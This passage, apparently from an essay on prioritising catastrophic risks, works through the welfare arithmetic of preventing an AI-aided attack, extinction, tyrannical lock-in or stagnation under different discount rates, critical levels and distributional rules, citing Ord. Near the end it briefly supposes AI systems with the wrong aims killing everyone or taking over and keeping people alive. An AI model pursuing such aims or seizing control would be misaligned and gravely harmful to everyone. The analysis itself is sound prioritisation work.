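Suppose £1 billion would lower the chance of the attack by 2 percentage points or the chance of extinction by 0.05, a ratio of 40. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the programme against extinction is worth 0.22 units and the programme against the attack 0.06, so extinction still comes first. At 0.5%, the value of the programme against extinction falls to 0.05 units, and the programme against the attack ranks higher. Two people who both consider themselves very patient could therefore disagree about which programme to fund, although they would agree if all four harms were equally cheap to prevent.

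The same arithmetic applies to cost. If one programme costs a fortieth as much as another and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by the same amount, the fund can buy forty such programmes for the same money, at least until the cheap opportunities run out. For the distributional rules, multiplying a loss by its probability also assumes that the fund maximises the expected score. A planner averse to catastrophes would not accept that assumption.

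Ord adds that an improvement is permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise. Suppose the fund stops one would-be dictator, but another uses the same technology to take power two generations later. The programme has then saved 30 units instead of 555. Ord thinks efforts to prevent extinction pass this test more easily, because extinction is irreversible. But if a second dangerous AI system causes extinction two generations later, preventing it the first time has saved only 40 units out of 740.

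The value of preventing one harm can also depend on the likelihood of another. In the undiscounted sum, preventing extinction is worth 20 units for each later generation only if those generations will live well. If survivors have a one-in-three chance of ending up in lock-in, each generation saved has an expected welfare of 20 − 15 ÷ 3 = 15 units. Lock-in also destroys 15 units per generation, so reducing either risk by a percentage point is worth the same, as long as the risk of extinction is small. With δ at zero and no special concern for the worse off, someone who thinks the chance of lock-in is higher than one in three should rank it first.

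### The critical level

So far, extinction has counted as a loss of 20 units for every missing generation. With a critical level above zero, the loss per generation is 20 minus that level. The losses from the other harms don't change, because the same number of people live whether or not those harms occur.

In the undiscounted sum, a critical level of 5 lowers the loss from extinction from 740 to 555, the same as the loss from lock-in. The two tie because lives under lock-in are then at the critical level and add nothing to the total. At a critical level of 8, the loss from extinction is 444, which ranks it between lock-in and stagnation. At 10, extinction ties with stagnation, and at 20 it is no loss. Neither discounting nor taking square roots of both the welfare and the critical level changes the critical levels at which these ties occur.

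A fund choosing between preventing extinction and preventing lock-in therefore needs to know how bad life under lock-in would be and how good a life must be for adding it to count as an improvement. If lock-in lowered welfare to −5, where lives are not worth living, the loss would be 25 units per generation, and lock-in would rank above extinction even with a critical level of zero.

Under rank-discounting, the critical level matters much less. Raising it from 0 to 5 reduces the loss from extinction in generation 4 from 2.0 to 1.5. Extinction already ranked last at a critical level of 0, because the rule gives almost no weight to large numbers of generations that are better off than the present one.

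### Which real risks fit

The attack most resembles an AI-aided release of a dangerous pathogen, or the sabotage of power and water supplies. But a loss of 3 units is enormous. It means everyone alive loses 30% of their welfare for 25 years. An attack that wiped out all welfare for a month, followed by a full recovery, would cause a loss of 10 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.03 units, about a ninetieth as much. Many of the attacks security agencies plan for are smaller still.

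The assumption of complete recovery is also doubtful for a pathogen. If one attack in a hundred led to extinction from generation 1 onward, the undiscounted expected loss would rise by 8 units, from 3 to about 11. At a 3% discount rate, it would rise by only 0.2. Someone with a low discount rate might therefore support biological defences mainly because of the rare worst case, and would spend the money differently, for example on shelters that could keep a small population alive.

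Lock-in is plausible under a regime that no longer needs the loyalty of human soldiers and officials, but it is doubtful whether it would last for 37 generations, or 925 years. If the regime has a 10% chance of collapsing each generation, after which welfare returns to 20, the expected number of bad generations falls to about ten. The undiscounted loss then falls from 555 to 147, well below the 370 from permanent stagnation. At a 3% discount rate, however, the loss from lock-in is still 1.4 times the loss from stagnation, and the two are equal at a rate of about 0.7%. A discount rate can therefore change the ranking of harms that begin at the same time if one of them is likely to end sooner.

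The example also leaves out inequality under the regime. If a small elite lived well, applying maximin or the square roots to individual people would make the lock-in look worse than it does in the table.

Stagnation could come from AI systems that keep today's values in force while providing for everyone's needs. It might last longer than tyranny, since comfortable people have less reason to revolt. Its rank depends more than that of any other harm on how good the future would otherwise have been. If later generations could expect welfare of only 12 without the harm, the undiscounted losses would be 444 for extinction, 259 for lock-in and 74 for stagnation. If they could expect 40, the losses would be 1,480, 1,295 and 1,110, which are much closer in relative terms. Someone who adds up welfare and is very optimistic about AI would therefore see a merely comfortable future as a disaster.

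Extinction covers the case where AI systems with the wrong aims kill everyone. A takeover that leaves people alive counts as lock-in or stagnation, depending on how the systems treat them. Published estimates of existential risk, such as Ord's, often combine these outcomes. He suggests that an existential catastrophe could leave the future with at most about a tenth of its value. The lock-in in the example keeps a quarter, so it would fall outside his definition, but a harsher one that left welfare at 1 would fall inside it. A fund that starts from an estimate of existential risk from AI, say 10%, has to divide it among these outcomes before using the table. If 6 percentage points are extinction and 4 are lasting misery, maximin and the shortfall rule give weight only to the 4.
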